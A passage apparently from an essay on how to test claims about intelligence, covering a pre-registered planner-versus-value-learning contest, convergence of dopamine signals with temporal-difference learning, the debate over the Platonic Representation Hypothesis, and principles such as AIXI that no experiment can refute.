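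Both teams would agree beforehand on how to interpret the result. Planner wins in at least 27 of the 40 domains would count against the claim that learning values directly is just as good. Wins in 20 or fewer would count against the claim that a world model helps an agent adapt to new goals. A result from 21 to 26 would be inconclusive. If the two methods were equally good, the planner would win 27 or more domains only about 2% of the time. If it had a 75% chance of winning each domain, it would reach 27 about 90% of the time and win 20 or fewer in under 0.1% of contests.

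The losing team could still blame its engineering. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with assumptions about the equipment and everything else involved. Here those assumptions include the quality of the code and, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed, the harness. Having three independent teams build each side would make that excuse less convincing, especially if all three teams on one side lost.

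### When different learners reach the same solution

If learners with nothing in common keep arriving at the same method, the method probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. The best example is temporal-difference learning, in which a program predicts future reward and corrects itself whenever the prediction changes. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like this correction signal. If a light always comes before a drink of juice, the cells come to fire at the light instead of the juice, and they stop firing if the juice doesn't arrive. The two cases aren't fully independent, though, because Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method while modelling how animals learn.

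Most of the recent work compares representations, the lists of numbers that networks compute from their inputs. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence was neighbour overlap. If four of a dog photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in two networks, the overlap is 40%.

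Networks can look more alike by chance when they are larger, or when researchers compare only their most similar layers. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenged the hypothesis on these grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffled the data so that each item was paired with the wrong counterpart, measured how much similarity remained by chance, and corrected the scores for it. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more on which items were most alike, a measure called neighbour overlap, but their agreement on how far apart items were overall mostly stopped rising.

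Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the second trend when applied to the best match among many layers. It is therefore still an open question whether the overall arrangements converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers disagree on what the representations converge to.

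Shared training data could produce much of this agreement without any shared principle. A program that only counts which words occur together will place "Monday" close to "Tuesday", and so will a large neural network, because people use the two words in similar ways in the text both programs learn from. The data for image networks and text networks also have a common source, since people choose what to photograph and what to write about.

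Shared design has a similar effect. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. The models with random weights have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their architecture or from the measure. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

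Researchers could separate these causes by changing one at a time, first training one kind of network on unrelated collections of data, then training very different kinds of learner on a single collection. If similarity depends mainly on the data, a common principle is a poor explanation for it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a related test of whether the factors that supposedly drive convergence, such as size and competence, also make models more similar to human brains. However, language models learn from text that people wrote, so even a clear positive result would be ambiguous, and animal brains would make better comparisons.

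Even when brains and machines truly converge on the same solution, the match may not show which principle produced it. Cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and image networks learn similar edge detectors. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained such detectors from a program designed to describe photographs using as few active units as possible, which is a form of compression. But networks trained only to name the objects in photographs develop them too. Several principles lead to edge detectors because edges are so useful for describing pictures.

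Networks can also give the same answers by different methods. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes in a network's design can lead it to add remainders by a method other than the clock-like one Nanda and colleagues had described. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone cannot show that two networks represent the same thing, and that researchers should look at how each one uses its representations in a task.

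### Principles that no experiment can refute

All these designs assume that a principle predicts something. Some principles do not, because they are definitions or descriptions of an ideal.

| Principle | Kind | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Definition | Rankings that nobody finds useful |
| An ideal agent acts as AIXI does | Idealisation | Closer approximations that perform no better |
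| Slow and fast modules improve reasoning | Empirical claim | An equally good network without them |

No experiment can show that a definition is false. When people did no better than Q-learning on a test based on the Legg–Hutter measure, a defender of the measure could accept the ranking. The free energy principle is similar, because its testable claims are in the models built on it.

An idealisation can be useful if engineers learn something new from it. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel, such as a telephone line, has a maximum rate for reliable communication. No experiment could refute the theorem, but engineers could use it to measure how far their codes fell short of the limit, and in 1993 a new family, turbo codes, came close to it. AIXI has been less useful in this way, because nobody can calculate the best possible score for an ordinary task and compare a real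 agent with it. Solomonoff's theory has been somewhat more useful. Li and Teng used it to prove that a network with an excellent average score can still fail badly on rare tasks, which gives developers a specific weakness to look for.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested judging a research programme by whether it keeps predicting new facts or only adjusts to facts others have found. By this standard, a principle deserves very little credit if it is cited only after a machine succeeds. To deserve more, it should have led its supporters to build or test something that others would not have tried.

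A principle can also be useful when its explanation is wrong. Sapient's comparison with the brain led to a small network that revises its answers, and the revision turned out to matter more than the brain-inspired hierarchy. Jolicoeur-Martineau started from Sapient's design and dropped the biology.
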